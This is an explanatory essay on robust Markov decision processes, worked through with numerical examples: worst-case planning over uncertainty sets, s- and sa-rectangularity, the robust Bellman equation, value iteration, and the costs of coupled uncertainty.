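# Robust and worst-case planning when transition dynamics are uncertain

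## Planning without knowing how the world responds

Robust planning is a method for choosing what to do when the planner does not know exactly how its actions will change the world. The planner lists the ways the world might respond, evaluates each plan under the response that is worst for that plan, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result. Statisticians, economists and operations researchers all have versions of this rule. When one decision changes the situation for the next, most of the theory uses a mathematical model called the Markov decision process.

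### An old car as a decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. For example, suppose someone owns an old car that either runs or is scrap at the start of each month. While it runs, she can drive it as it is or pay for a service first. A month of driving is worth 10 units to her and a service costs 2, so a month with a service is worth 8. The car has a 2% chance of breaking down permanently in a month without a service, and no chance in a month with one. Scrap is worth nothing.

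Those percentages are the transition dynamics. The process is Markov because they depend only on the current state and action. A car that runs today has the same chance of lasting the month whatever happened to it last year. (If this is implausible, the modeller can add the car's age to the state.) A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "service every month". It can involve chance and can depend on everything that has happened so far.

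Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, scores a policy π under dynamics P by its expected discounted return:

$$R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state. The expectation averages over random outcomes when the planner follows π and transitions follow P. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. 1 − γ can be read as the probability that the process ends at each step. With γ = 0.9, it is as if the owner had a one in ten chance each month of moving abroad and leaving the car behind.

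If she always drives on, she gets 10 now and, with probability 0.98, is in the same position next month. The return V satisfies V = 10 + 0.9 × 0.98 × V, which gives about 84.7. Monthly servicing gives V = 8 + 0.9V, or 80, so she should drive on. No mixture of the two would do better, because every MDP with finitely many states and actions and known dynamics has an optimal policy that fixes one action for each state. Dynamic programming finds such a policy by computing the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it.

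### When the estimate is slightly wrong

The planner has to estimate the 2%. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the most natural procedure, which is to try each action in each state a number of times, count how often each next state follows, and compute the best policy as though those frequencies were the true probabilities. The frequencies make up the nominal model, the planner's single best estimate of the dynamics.

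Suppose the owner finds records covering fifty months of driving in similar cars, with one breakdown. If the true monthly rate were 5%, such records would show at most one breakdown about 28% of the time, so they are only weak evidence against that rate. At 5%, driving on returns only 69, compared with 80 from servicing. Servicing becomes the better policy at a breakdown rate of just under 2.8%, less than one percentage point above her estimate of 2%.

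The plan is so sensitive because the same error enters the calculation again at every step, in this case through the formula 10/(0.1 + 0.9p), where p is the breakdown rate. Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, derive upper limits on the loss by tracking how the error grows as values are computed backwards. In larger problems the return depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, and Grand-Clément points out that it is unclear whether a policy that does well under the estimated dynamics will do well even under dynamics close to them.

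Comparing many policies on a noisy model also introduces bias, because the planner will tend to pick one whose value the noise has inflated. On average, the chosen policy will then perform worse than the model predicted, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, observe that the effect is worse in sequential problems, where the mistaken belief persists through the whole planning period.

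### The robust objective

A robust planner replaces the nominal model with an uncertainty set, written $\mathcal{P}$, which contains all the transition dynamics that it treats as possible. A simple choice is a box around the estimate: all dynamics whose probabilities lie within some ε of the observed frequencies, with a smaller ε wherever the planner has more observations. The planner then solves

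$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; R(\pi, P)$$

A robust MDP is an MDP with an uncertainty set, where we judge each policy by its worst expected return over the set. Suppose the car owner thinks any breakdown rate between 1% and 5% is possible. Her two policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | Return at 1% | Return at 2% (nominal) | Return at 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 91.7 | 84.7 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
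| Service every month | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The robust choice is to service. By servicing, she gives up 4.7 units if the nominal rate is right, and 11.7 if the car is better than it looks. If better data had narrowed the range to between 1% and 2.5%, the robust choice would have been to drive on, as in the nominal plan. How cautious the rule is therefore depends on the uncertainty set, and when the set has only one member, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

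The formula is commonly read as a zero-sum game. The planner announces a policy, and an adversary, whom many authors call nature, then picks the dynamics from $\mathcal{P}$ that are worst for that policy. In Grand-Clément's basic version, the adversary chooses once, before anything happens, while the planner's policy can respond to events as they unfold. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also consider a version in which nature may change the dynamics from one step to the next.

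Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, tested robust policies on a less tidy problem than the car. In his randomly generated stopping problems, a decision-maker watches a system move among 100 or 200 states and chooses when to stop and collect a reward. He estimated the dynamics from a simulated history at least a million steps long, then built uncertainty sets at various levels of statistical confidence. At 95% confidence, the robust policy's return on the nominal model was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high. Iyengar attributes this to the two policies differing in only a few critical states.

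He called the results preliminary, and they rest on three simulation runs. The comparison also favours the robust policy by construction, because he evaluated both policies on the same uncertainty set he had used to optimise the robust one, so the worst-case ratio could not have fallen below one. The test does show that the robust policy can perform only modestly worse on the nominal model.

### Randomness, ambiguity and opponents

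Chance, ignorance and hostility call for different responses, but describing the world as an adversary makes them easy to confuse. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) begin *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg that separates the first two. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. A bet pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability for black in urn B can explain this. If it is one half, all four bets are equally good, and at any other value, one of the bets on urn B is better than both bets on urn A.

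Urn A is a case of randomness inside a known model, because everybody knows the odds of drawing each ball. A robust planner handles this randomness as an ordinary planner would, by averaging over the possible outcomes according to their odds. An owner who was certain of the 2% would accept the gamble and drive on.

The odds in urn B are unknown. Iyengar, following the usage of decision analysts, reserves "uncertainty" for randomness with known probabilities and calls the urn B condition "ambiguity". Some economists call it Knightian uncertainty. These terms can be confusing, because the "uncertainty set" of a robust MDP describes ambiguity in Iyengar's sense (and some authors do call it an ambiguity set). Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people facing urn B consider a set of probabilities and value each bet at its minimum over that set. If the share of black balls could be anything from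 40% to 60%, each bet on urn B is worth 40 dollars to someone who cares only about the average payment, compared with 50 dollars for each bet on urn A. Data can reduce ambiguity but not randomness. With a few thousand more months of records, the owner could estimate the breakdown rate precisely, but she still couldn't predict the month in which her own car will fail.

A real opponent, such as a mechanic who earns more when cars break down, differs from the adversary in a robust MDP. The mechanic has his own aims, which need not be the exact opposite of the car owner's. He may not know her policy, and she may be able to bargain with him. The adversary in a robust MDP is imaginary, always knows the policy, and aims only to lower the return. The mathematics can still be the same. *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (Bagnell, Ng and Schneider, 2001) showed that the solution of a suitable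 two-player game gives the value of an uncertain MDP under its worst model. But a planner who only lacks data needs some other reason to act as though bad outcomes were likely, because she doesn't have the evidence that a real enemy would provide.

### From uncertain matrices to robust dynamic programming

The problem is nearly as old as the MDP, which goes back to work by Richard Bellman in 1957 and Ronald Howard in 1960. The technical report *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* appeared in August 1963. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) treated the problem both as a game and in a Bayesian way, in which the planner puts a probability distribution over the possible dynamics. For the game, it gave algorithms for a pessimist, who maximises the minimum return, and for an optimist, who maximises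 the maximum. The two solutions served as lower and upper bounds on the return in the Bayesian problem. Later work often described the unknown probabilities by linear inequalities, as *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (White and Eldeib, 1994) did. Inequalities can express both confidence limits and rough verbal statements of how likely something is.

Economists reached the same rule by asking which preferences would commit a person to it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem shows that a person ranks gambles by their minimum expected utility over some set of probability distributions exactly when the person's preferences satisfy uncertainty aversion, certainty-independence, and routine conditions on ordering and continuity. Urn B illustrates uncertainty aversion. Someone who is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red should be at least as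 happy to let a fair coin choose the colour, because the coin guarantees an even chance whatever the urn contains. Certainty-independence requires that the ranking of two gambles stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same fixed prize. The theorem gives the worst-case rule a rationale that does not depend on an enemy. It does not help anyone choose the set, though, because the set comes from the person's preferences and not from data. Iyengar made this criticism, and added that the economists had not looked for efficient ways to solve the resulting planning problem.

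Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar (2005) independently built uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions, so that a planner could determine the set by choosing a confidence level. Nilim and El Ghaoui argued that the earlier Bayesian approach requires a complete prior distribution over transition matrices, which planners rarely have, and that simple intervals around each probability can represent statistical error so poorly that the resulting policies are far too conservative. In a path-planning example, their robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary one, even when they had only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty.

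Both papers solve the problem with a variant of dynamic programming. Nilim and El Ghaoui report that this adds practically no computation, but in Iyengar's tests one robust algorithm took about twice as long as its ordinary counterpart with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000. The calculation remains feasible either way. It depends on an assumption called rectangularity, which concerns how freely the adversary may choose in each state, and Iyengar himself thought this assumption was not always appropriate.

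### Many successors, or a few safe states?

A planner that changes its actions out of caution will, over time, also end up in different states. It is not obvious whether worst-case planning pushes it towards states with many successors (states it can reach from there) or towards a few safe states. Both seem about equally plausible. A planner that distrusts its model might prefer many successors, because if one route fails another may still be open. It might also withdraw to a few states whose behaviour it can rely on, because it could be wrong about each additional route.

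The question matters for claims about power-seeking. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved that, for a wide range of possible goals, optimal agents tend to prefer states that keep many outcomes within reach. Their theorems concern agents that plan optimally for the true dynamics of their environment, but an agent that has to learn from limited data does not fully know those dynamics. If planning for the worst case strengthens the preference for open options, then a cautious agent would seek them more strongly than the theorems imply. If it weakens or reverses that preference, the theorems cannot support conclusions about how cautious agents behave without a further premise about what those agents are uncertain of.

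## Choosing the worst case separately in each state

A robust planner represents its uncertainty about the dynamics only through the uncertainty set, whose shape also determines whether the planning calculation is tractable. Most of the field uses rectangular sets, in which an adversary picks the worst dynamics for each state independently. Defenders of this assumption argue on practical grounds that it makes robust planning nearly as easy as ordinary planning, while even simple questions can be intractable without it.

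### A hard problem with no choices in it

Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues to show how hard the problem can be to solve. In the example, a traveller moves among n towns connected by one-way roads. She starts in her home town, earns 1 unit whenever she is there, and has no decisions to make. The adversary sets the probability that she takes each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must sum to one, as always, but here the probabilities on the roads into each town must also sum to one.

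The adversary lowers her return by keeping her away from home. The constraint on arrivals prevents it from trapping her somewhere else forever, and the longest average absence it can arrange is n steps, which would make her return 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary can reduce it to this value only if the roads allow a round trip that visits every town exactly once. So anyone who could compute the worst-case return of this fixed policy could also tell whether such a round trip exists. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which no known method solves quickly on every large network.

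Finding a good policy is harder still. With an arbitrary uncertainty set, the best policy may need to depend on the whole history, and there may be no single policy that is best for every initial state distribution.

The traveller's problem is hard because the constraint on arrivals links the towns. A planner, by contrast, can choose an action in one state without limiting its choices in the others. Grand-Clément points out that the planner and the adversary enter the formula for the return in much the same way, so the difference in difficulty must come from the sets they choose from. Rectangularity gives the adversary the planner's freedom to choose separately in each state.

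### Two kinds of rectangular set

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of its choices for the other states. Formally, the set is a Cartesian product over states:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{P}_s$$

Each member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ gives a next-state distribution for every action available in s. The set $\mathcal{P}$ is s-rectangular if, for any two of its members, using the first one's transitions in some states and the second one's in the rest always gives a member of $\mathcal{P}$.

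An sa-rectangular set lets the adversary choose separately for every pair of state and action:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{sa}$$

Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but not every s-rectangular set is sa-rectangular. Suppose a machine operator can use either of two lubricants, and knows only that each keeps the machine running for another month with a probability between 0.8 and 1. Her set is sa-rectangular and includes the case where both probabilities are 0.8. Suppose she also knows that the two probabilities average 0.9, perhaps because the supplier published a combined figure. If one is 0.8, the other must be 1. The adversary's choices for the two actions are now linked within a single state, so the set is still s-rectangular but no longer sa-rectangular.

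A box around estimated transition frequencies, with its own margin for each state and action, is sa-rectangular. This suits a planner who tried each action in each state separately, because the errors in the estimates are then independent. A common type of s-rectangular set limits the total deviation from the estimates in each state, and the adversary has to divide that total among the actions there. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, argue that this limit typically leads to better policies, for example when the planner estimates the set from data.

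### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the best achievable sum of the next reward and the discounted value of wherever the planner lands. This is the Bellman equation. For an sa-rectangular set, the robust version inserts a minimum:

$$v(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big]$$

For each action, the adversary picks the next-state distribution p that makes the bracket smallest on average, and the planner takes the action whose worst case is best. For an s-rectangular set, the adversary has to choose for all the actions together, and the planner may gain by randomising. The planner therefore maximises over probabilities π(a) of taking each action:

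$$v(s) = \max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_s} \; \sum_{a} \pi(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big]$$

These equations give the right answer because, against a fixed policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. It moves among the same states, its actions in state s are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is the planner's loss. The adversary therefore has a best reply that makes one fixed choice in each state and is worst for the planner from every starting state at once, so it gains nothing by changing its choice between visits. So if the set is rectangular, an adversary that can revise the dynamics at every step does no more harm to such a policy than one that must set them once at the beginning.

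### Why repeated updating converges

The unknown value v appears on both sides of the equation, so a planner cannot calculate it directly. The planner can instead start with a guess, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Tv denotes the values that one update produces from v. The method works because T is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together.

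Suppose two guesses v and w differ by at most d in every state. Hold the action and the next-state distribution fixed. The rewards are the same under both guesses, and the discounted next value is an average of numbers that differ by at most d, multiplied by γ. So the two one-step values differ by at most γd. Now let the adversary minimise. If every number in a collection shifts by at most γd, its minimum also shifts by at most γd. The same is true of the maximum when the planner chooses. Hence

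$$\lVert Tv - Tw \rVert_\infty \;\le\; \gamma\, \lVert v - w \rVert_\infty$$

where the double bars stand for the largest difference in any state. Since γ is below 1, repeated updates from any starting guess close in on a single vector v*, the only solution of the equation.

This argument doesn't use rectangularity. T is a contraction, and therefore has a fixed point, for any uncertainty set in which the minimum exists. Rectangularity makes that fixed point equal to the best worst-case return. A planner who runs the method on a set that isn't rectangular will still get an answer, with no warning that it solves a different problem.

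Robust value iteration repeats this update. After t sweeps through the states, the error is at most γᵗ times the initial error. The planner can stop once another sweep would change no state's value by more than ε(1 − γ), because the current values are then within ε of v*. It then takes, in each state, the choice that attains the maximum in the update. Grand-Clément shows that the worst-case value of the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε when γ = 0.9. Longer horizons need more sweeps. Guaranteeing that the error halves takes 7 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and 69 when it is 0.99.

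### A machine that can fail for good

The operator of a working machine faces a choice much like the car owner's. Running it hard gives a reward of 1 this month and keeps it working with probability p. If it fails, the reward is 0 from then on. Running it gently gives a reward of 0.5 this month and never breaks it. The discount factor is 0.9.

Running gently forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Running hard forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9p), which is 5.26 at the nominal estimate p = 0.9, so an ordinary planner runs the machine hard. At p = 0.8, running hard is worth 3.57. The two choices are equally good at p = 8/9, just below the nominal estimate.

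Now let the operator allow any p from 0.8 to 0.95. A running machine is worth more than a broken one, so the adversary always picks 0.8. The robust Bellman equation for the running state becomes

$$v = \max\{\, 0.5 + 0.9v, \;\; 1 + 0.72v \,\}$$

and its solution is v = 5, with the gentle action. Value iteration from a starting guess of 0 gets there as follows.

| Sweep | Gentle: 0.5 + 0.9v | Hard: 1 + 0.72v | New v |
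|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 5 | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 6 | 3.09 | 3.07 | 3.09 |
| Limit | 5.00 | 4.60 | 5.00 |

The value after t sweeps is the best worst-case return when t months remain, so the switch at the sixth sweep can be read as the point where enough time remains to make protecting the machine worthwhile. The calculation also finds the right action long before it finds the right value. The gentle action is always better from the sixth sweep on, but v does not come within 0.01 of 5 until the 56th.

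The upper end of the operator's range does not affect her decision, so she would choose the same way even if she thought p might be as high as 0.999.

The example doesn't show whether robust planning favours many successors or a few safe states. The robust planner chose the gentle action, which has one possible next state, over the hard action, which has two. But it also kept the machine, so it can still choose either action next month.

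### When it pays to toss a coin

With an sa-rectangular set, the planner never needs to randomise. The adversary minimises separately for each action, so the worst-case value of a mixture of actions is the weighted average of their individual worst-case values. That average cannot exceed the largest of those values, so the planner does at least as well by taking the action with the highest worst-case value. Grand-Clément proves that some policy that fixes one action in each state is optimal from every starting point.

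The two lubricants show why s-rectangular sets are different. Suppose running the machine hard earns 1 with either lubricant, and the gentle option is still worth 5. If the operator always uses the same lubricant, the adversary makes it the bad one, and she gets 3.57. If she tosses a fair coin each month to choose the lubricant, the machine's chance of surviving the month is the average of the two probabilities, which is 0.9 whatever the adversary does. Her return is then 5.26, which beats running gently. Without the information about the average, the adversary could set both probabilities to 0.8, tossing a coin would not help, and she would run the machine gently. Each lubricant has the same range of possible quality in both versions, so the decision changes because of the link between them.

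The adversary does best here by making both lubricants equally good, at 0.9. The operator is then indifferent between them, but she still has to toss the coin, because if her choice were predictable, the adversary would have a better option than making them equal.

It can choose this middle case only if the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Suppose that one lubricant is perfect and the other has a survival probability of 0.8, with nothing in between. The operator can then do better by tossing the coin once and using the same lubricant from then on. Half the time she picks the perfect one and gets 10, and half the time she gets 3.57, for an average of 6.79. No policy that depends only on the current state can match this, because she has to remember which lubricant she started with. Grand-Clément proves that for s-rectangular sets that are convex and compact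 (closed, so that a worst case exists), some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal among all policies. This can fail if an s-rectangular set isn't convex, but for sa-rectangular sets compactness is enough.

Randomised policies have practical drawbacks. A hospital may struggle to explain why it chose different treatments at random for two patients in the same condition. The optimal probabilities can also be irrational even when every input is a whole number or a simple fraction. In one of Grand-Clément's examples with two states, the planner should take the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The irrational probabilities matter little, because value iteration yields approximate policies anyway. Grand-Clément also shows that the number of actions the planner needs to mix in a state is at most one more than the number of independent directions in which the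 adversary can vary the transitions there. In the lubricant example there is one such direction, so two actions are enough.

### Two stochastic games

The two kinds of rectangularity differ in what the adversary sees before it chooses. Ou and Bi, following earlier work by Yann Le Tallec, describe the sa-rectangular adversary as observing the planner's action and then reacting. The s-rectangular adversary must commit before it sees the action. In the machine shop, the sa-rectangular adversary waits until the operator reaches for a lubricant and then spoils that one, while the s-rectangular adversary has to spoil the lubricants before the coin lands.

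Both situations correspond to stochastic games, in which two players' moves jointly determine how a system changes state. An sa-rectangular robust MDP is a turn-based game. In state s, the planner chooses an action a. This leads to an intermediate position (s, a), where the adversary chooses a distribution from $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$. The next state is drawn from that distribution, and the planner moves again. Each step of the MDP becomes two moves, so the discount per move is the square root of γ, and the rewards are rescaled to match.

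A robust MDP does not automatically match a stochastic game, because players in the game may randomise and may remember everything, including each other's past moves, whereas the adversary in the basic robust MDP makes one choice at the outset. Grand-Clément notes that this difference does not matter for discounted returns and compact sets, because both players then have optimal strategies that fix one move in each position, so neither gains from randomising or remembering.

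An s-rectangular robust MDP corresponds to the kind of game Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, in which two players choose simultaneously in each state. The planner may need to randomise because, as in matching pennies, a player may lose by being predictable.

For both kinds of game, under the conditions on compactness and convexity above, the order in which the players announce their plans does not affect the value:

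$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P) \;=\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \max_{\pi} R(\pi, P)$$

The standard minimax theorems don't directly prove this, because they need a payoff that is concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's. The return is neither, because it multiplies together probabilities from many successive steps. One of Grand-Clément's proofs applies the theorem to a single step in a single state, where the payoff is linear in each player's choice, and uses the contraction property to extend the result to the whole problem. The reason is simpler in the sa-rectangular case. Given the values of the next states, the worst distribution for a pair (s, a) is the same whatever the planner's policy, so the adversary does just as well by choosing first.

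The equality means that there is a pair (π*, P*) in which each is a best reply to the other. The robust policy π* is therefore also an ordinary optimal policy for P*, one particular member of the uncertainty set. An observer who saw only its behaviour could mistake this kind of robust planner for an ordinary planner with a single pessimistic model. P* depends on the rewards, so if broken machines earned money, the worst-case p would be different.

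### Faster updates for linked actions

The running time of robust value iteration depends on how quickly the planner can solve the max-min problem in each state. With an sa-rectangular set, it solves one small minimisation per action and takes the largest result. With an s-rectangular set, it must choose the action probabilities while allowing for the adversary's reply. Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues did this in 2013 by passing each update to a commercial solver as a linear or conic programme, which is practical mainly for small problems.

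Ho and colleagues' method relies on the adversary having a budget for each state. To hold a state's value down to some number θ, the adversary has to bring every action down to θ, because the planner would use any action it missed. The method computes the smallest departure from the nominal probabilities that achieves this for each action separately. If these departures together fit within the budget, the adversary can reach θ, and the state's value is the lowest θ it can reach. This replaces one large problem with a series of small ones, which Ho and colleagues call projection problems. They give exact methods for two ways of measuring the departures and approximate methods for two more.

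They report that their algorithms solve s-rectangular problems several orders of magnitude faster than state-of-the-art commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary MDPs. The large gap with commercial solvers is unsurprising, because general-purpose solvers do not exploit this structure. A comparison with a specialised algorithm is more informative. For one common set, the running time grows more slowly, by one order of magnitude, than that of an algorithm Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann published in 2018. The results cover only s-rectangular sets in which the departures add up action by action. This excludes some ellipsoids, for example, and sets in which a few hidden factors drive all the transitions.

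Other shortcuts also have drawbacks. Esther Derman and colleagues showed in 2021 that some s-rectangular problems are equivalent to ordinary MDPs with an added penalty, so they can be solved almost as fast. But Ho and colleagues object that the adversary in that version may use "probabilities" that are negative or do not sum to one, so the resulting policy can guard against impossible dynamics. In 2024, Grand-Clément and Petrik published a formulation of the entire problem as a single convex programme. It might one day help to prove that robust MDPs are solvable in polynomial time, but at present it relies on exponentially large coefficients and is too slow to use.

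### Whether anything weaker would do

Rectangularity is a strong assumption, but it is difficult to find a weaker one that still permits dynamic programming, as a variant of the machine example shows. Suppose the machine uses one lubricant of unknown thickness all year, and winter and summer alternate. Thick oil harms the machine in winter and protects it in summer, and thin oil does the opposite. When run hard, the machine survives a winter with probability q and a summer with probability 1.8 − q, where q may be anything from 0.8 to 1. Because the same q determines both survival probabilities, the uncertainty set is not rectangular.

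If an operator makes one decision per season and always runs the machine hard, her worst case starting in winter is thick oil (q = 0.8), with a return of 4.89. Starting in summer, her worst case is thin oil (q = 1), also with a return of 4.89. If a coin flip decides the starting season, the worst case must be a single oil for both starts, so the worst expected return rises to 5.14. Dynamic programming assigns one value to each state and averages these values over the possible starting states, which here gives 4.89 rather than 5.14. The robust Bellman equation gives an even lower value, 3.57, because it lets the oil be thick every winter and thin every summer. This is a valid lower bound on the return, but no actual oil could produce a return that low.

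Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, identify the property that the oil lacks and call it simultaneous solvability. An uncertainty set has this property if, however numbers are assigned to the possible transitions, one member of the set minimises the expected number in every state at once. The adversary needs q = 0.8 to minimise the chance of survival in winter and q = 1 to minimise it in summer, so no single oil minimises both.

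They prove that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are essentially the only ones for which dynamic programming can evaluate policies correctly in every case. Grand-Clément's notes give a matching result for finding the best policy. For a convex, compact set, the robust Bellman equation gives the optimal worst-case return for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions exactly when the set is s-rectangular.

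Similarly, if a convex, compact set guarantees, for all rewards and discount factors, a policy that is best from every starting distribution, then the set is s-rectangular. If a compact set guarantees a deterministic policy of this kind, its convex hull (the set together with all mixtures of its members) is sa-rectangular. The proofs need only a discount factor of zero, where only the first step counts. The trouble therefore appears as soon as the planner may start in more than one state, even when no errors build up over a long horizon.

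These theorems are about methods that must work for all reward functions, but a planner usually has only one. Grand-Clément and colleagues therefore also study rewards that depend on the current state and action but not on the next state. Some other sets then become compatible with dynamic programming. The best known are r-rectangular sets, where every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few underlying factors and the adversary varies each factor independently. But evaluating a policy over an r-rectangular set gives exactly the same result as evaluating it over the smallest rectangular set that contains it, so describing the uncertainty more realistically does not make the worst case milder.

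The plain Bellman equation gives the right answer only when the set is equivalent to a rectangular one, so critics who find rectangular planning too cautious cannot keep the equation and just substitute a more realistic set. This does not rule out planning with other sets. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that approximate methods remain available, as do algorithms designed for sets with some special structure.

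## Linking the uncertainty across states

The main objection to rectangular sets is that they let the adversary combine worst cases that could not happen together. Suppose a doctor is unsure how strong a drug is. This one unknown affects patients at every stage of the disease, but a rectangular set treats each stage separately. The adversary can therefore choose whichever strength is worst for the patients at each stage, even though the drug has only one strength. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives a minimal example of such a link, in which the same unknown appears in the transitions out of two states.

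*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) describes two common sources of such links. One is hidden factors, such as a patient's genetic background, that influence many transitions at once. The other is joint estimation. A planner who estimates all the transition probabilities together gets a single limit on the total error, so a large error in one estimate restricts how large the others can be. A box with a separate margin for each probability does not include this limit. If ten independent estimates each have a 2.5% chance of exceeding their margin in the harmful direction, the chance that all ten do is about one in 10¹⁶.

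The rectangular value is still a valid lower bound on the return, as it was for the seasonal oil. But if the bound is far too low, the planner may reject a good plan.

### A courier between two towns

A variant of one of Grand-Clément's examples shows how large the gap can be. A courier serves two towns, North and South, and does one job a day. Wherever she is, her next job is in North with probability λ and in South with probability 1 − λ. She earns 1 if the next job is in the town she is already in, and nothing if it is in the other. She starts in North, the discount factor is 0.9, and she knows only that λ is between 0.2 and 0.8.

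On the first day she earns λ on average. On each later day she is in North with probability λ and in South with probability 1 − λ, so she earns λ² + (1 − λ)² on average. Her return is therefore

$$R(\lambda) = \lambda + 9\,\big[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\big]$$

The courier's return is lowest, at 4.99, when λ ≈ 0.47. The smallest rectangular set that contains these dynamics has a separate λ for each town, so the adversary uses 0.2 while she is in North and 0.8 while she is in South. She then has a one in five chance of a local job every day, and her return is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. A rectangular planner would therefore take an office job worth 3, even though the courier's job is worth at least 4.98 for every λ in her range.

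### Choosing once or choosing every day

The figure of 4.99 is for a λ that never changes. Grand-Clément also considers adversaries that choose new dynamics at every step and distinguishes them by what they know when they choose.

| What the adversary may do | Courier's worst-case return |
|---|---|
| Choose one λ for good | 4.99 |
| Choose a new λ every day, knowing where she was yesterday but not where she is today | 3.08 |
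| Choose a new λ every day, knowing where she is today | 2.00 |

The adversary in the middle row alternates λ between 0.2 and 0.8. If it set λ to 0.2 yesterday, she is in South today with probability 0.8, so it sets λ to 0.8. It is wrong about her location one time in five, so after the first day she gets a local job 32% of the time, compared with 20% when the adversary knows where she is.

In the last row, the link between the towns has no effect. Grand-Clément proves that this holds in general. If the adversary chooses anew at every step after seeing the current state, then any policy that depends only on that state has the same worst case over the original set as over the smallest s-rectangular set containing it. If the adversary also sees the action, the same is true of the smallest sa-rectangular set. This is because a planner is in only one state at a time. A storm may hit every road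 in a region, but a driver is on only one of them, and if the adversary can choose tomorrow's weather freely, today's storm does not restrict that choice.

So the case for coupled sets depends on something that persists over time, such as a drug's true strength, which stays the same from one visit to the next. A planner who expects the dynamics themselves to keep shifting, and cannot say how one shift limits the next, has much less reason to object to a rectangular set.

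The timing of the adversary's choice sometimes makes no difference. Suppose the courier instead earns 1 for every day she spends in North. All three adversaries then set λ to 0.2 every day, and she gets 2.8. For policies that depend only on the current state, the timing never matters with a rectangular set (see the previous section). With a coupled set, the timing doesn't matter when one member is worst from every state, as λ = 0.2 is here.

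The adversary in the middle row is harder to analyse because it has to act on a belief about which state the planner is in. The planner may also need to vary its behaviour over time. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the best policy that depends only on the current state guarantees 3/10, while one that also depends on the time step guarantees 5/16.

### What the planner gives up

The traveller's problem showed that computing the worst case of a fixed policy can be intractable when the set is coupled. Ou and Bi recount that Bagnell and colleagues in 2001 and Wiesemann and colleagues in 2013 gave different proofs that planning over general sets is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Planning is hard even with only two candidate models. The planner can easily evaluate a simple policy by computing its return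 under each model and taking the lower one, but Grand-Clément notes that finding the policy that maximizes this lower return is NP-hard.

Coupling can also make memory valuable. Suppose the courier now decides each night whether to wait in the town of her latest job or drive to the other one. If she waits, she earns nothing when the next job is in the same town and loses 1 when it is in the other. If she drives, she earns 1 when the next job is in the other town and loses 1 otherwise. As before, λ is fixed somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

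If her policy can depend only on where she is, her best policy is to wait with probability 2/3, which loses a third of a unit per day whatever λ is. In a version of this problem where λ can be anything from 0 to 1, Grand-Clément improves on this by having her note the town of one early job and assume from then on that this town is the busier one. Her average loss is then at most a quarter of a unit per day. If she instead keeps records until she knows λ, her long-run loss is at most a ninth of a unit per day.

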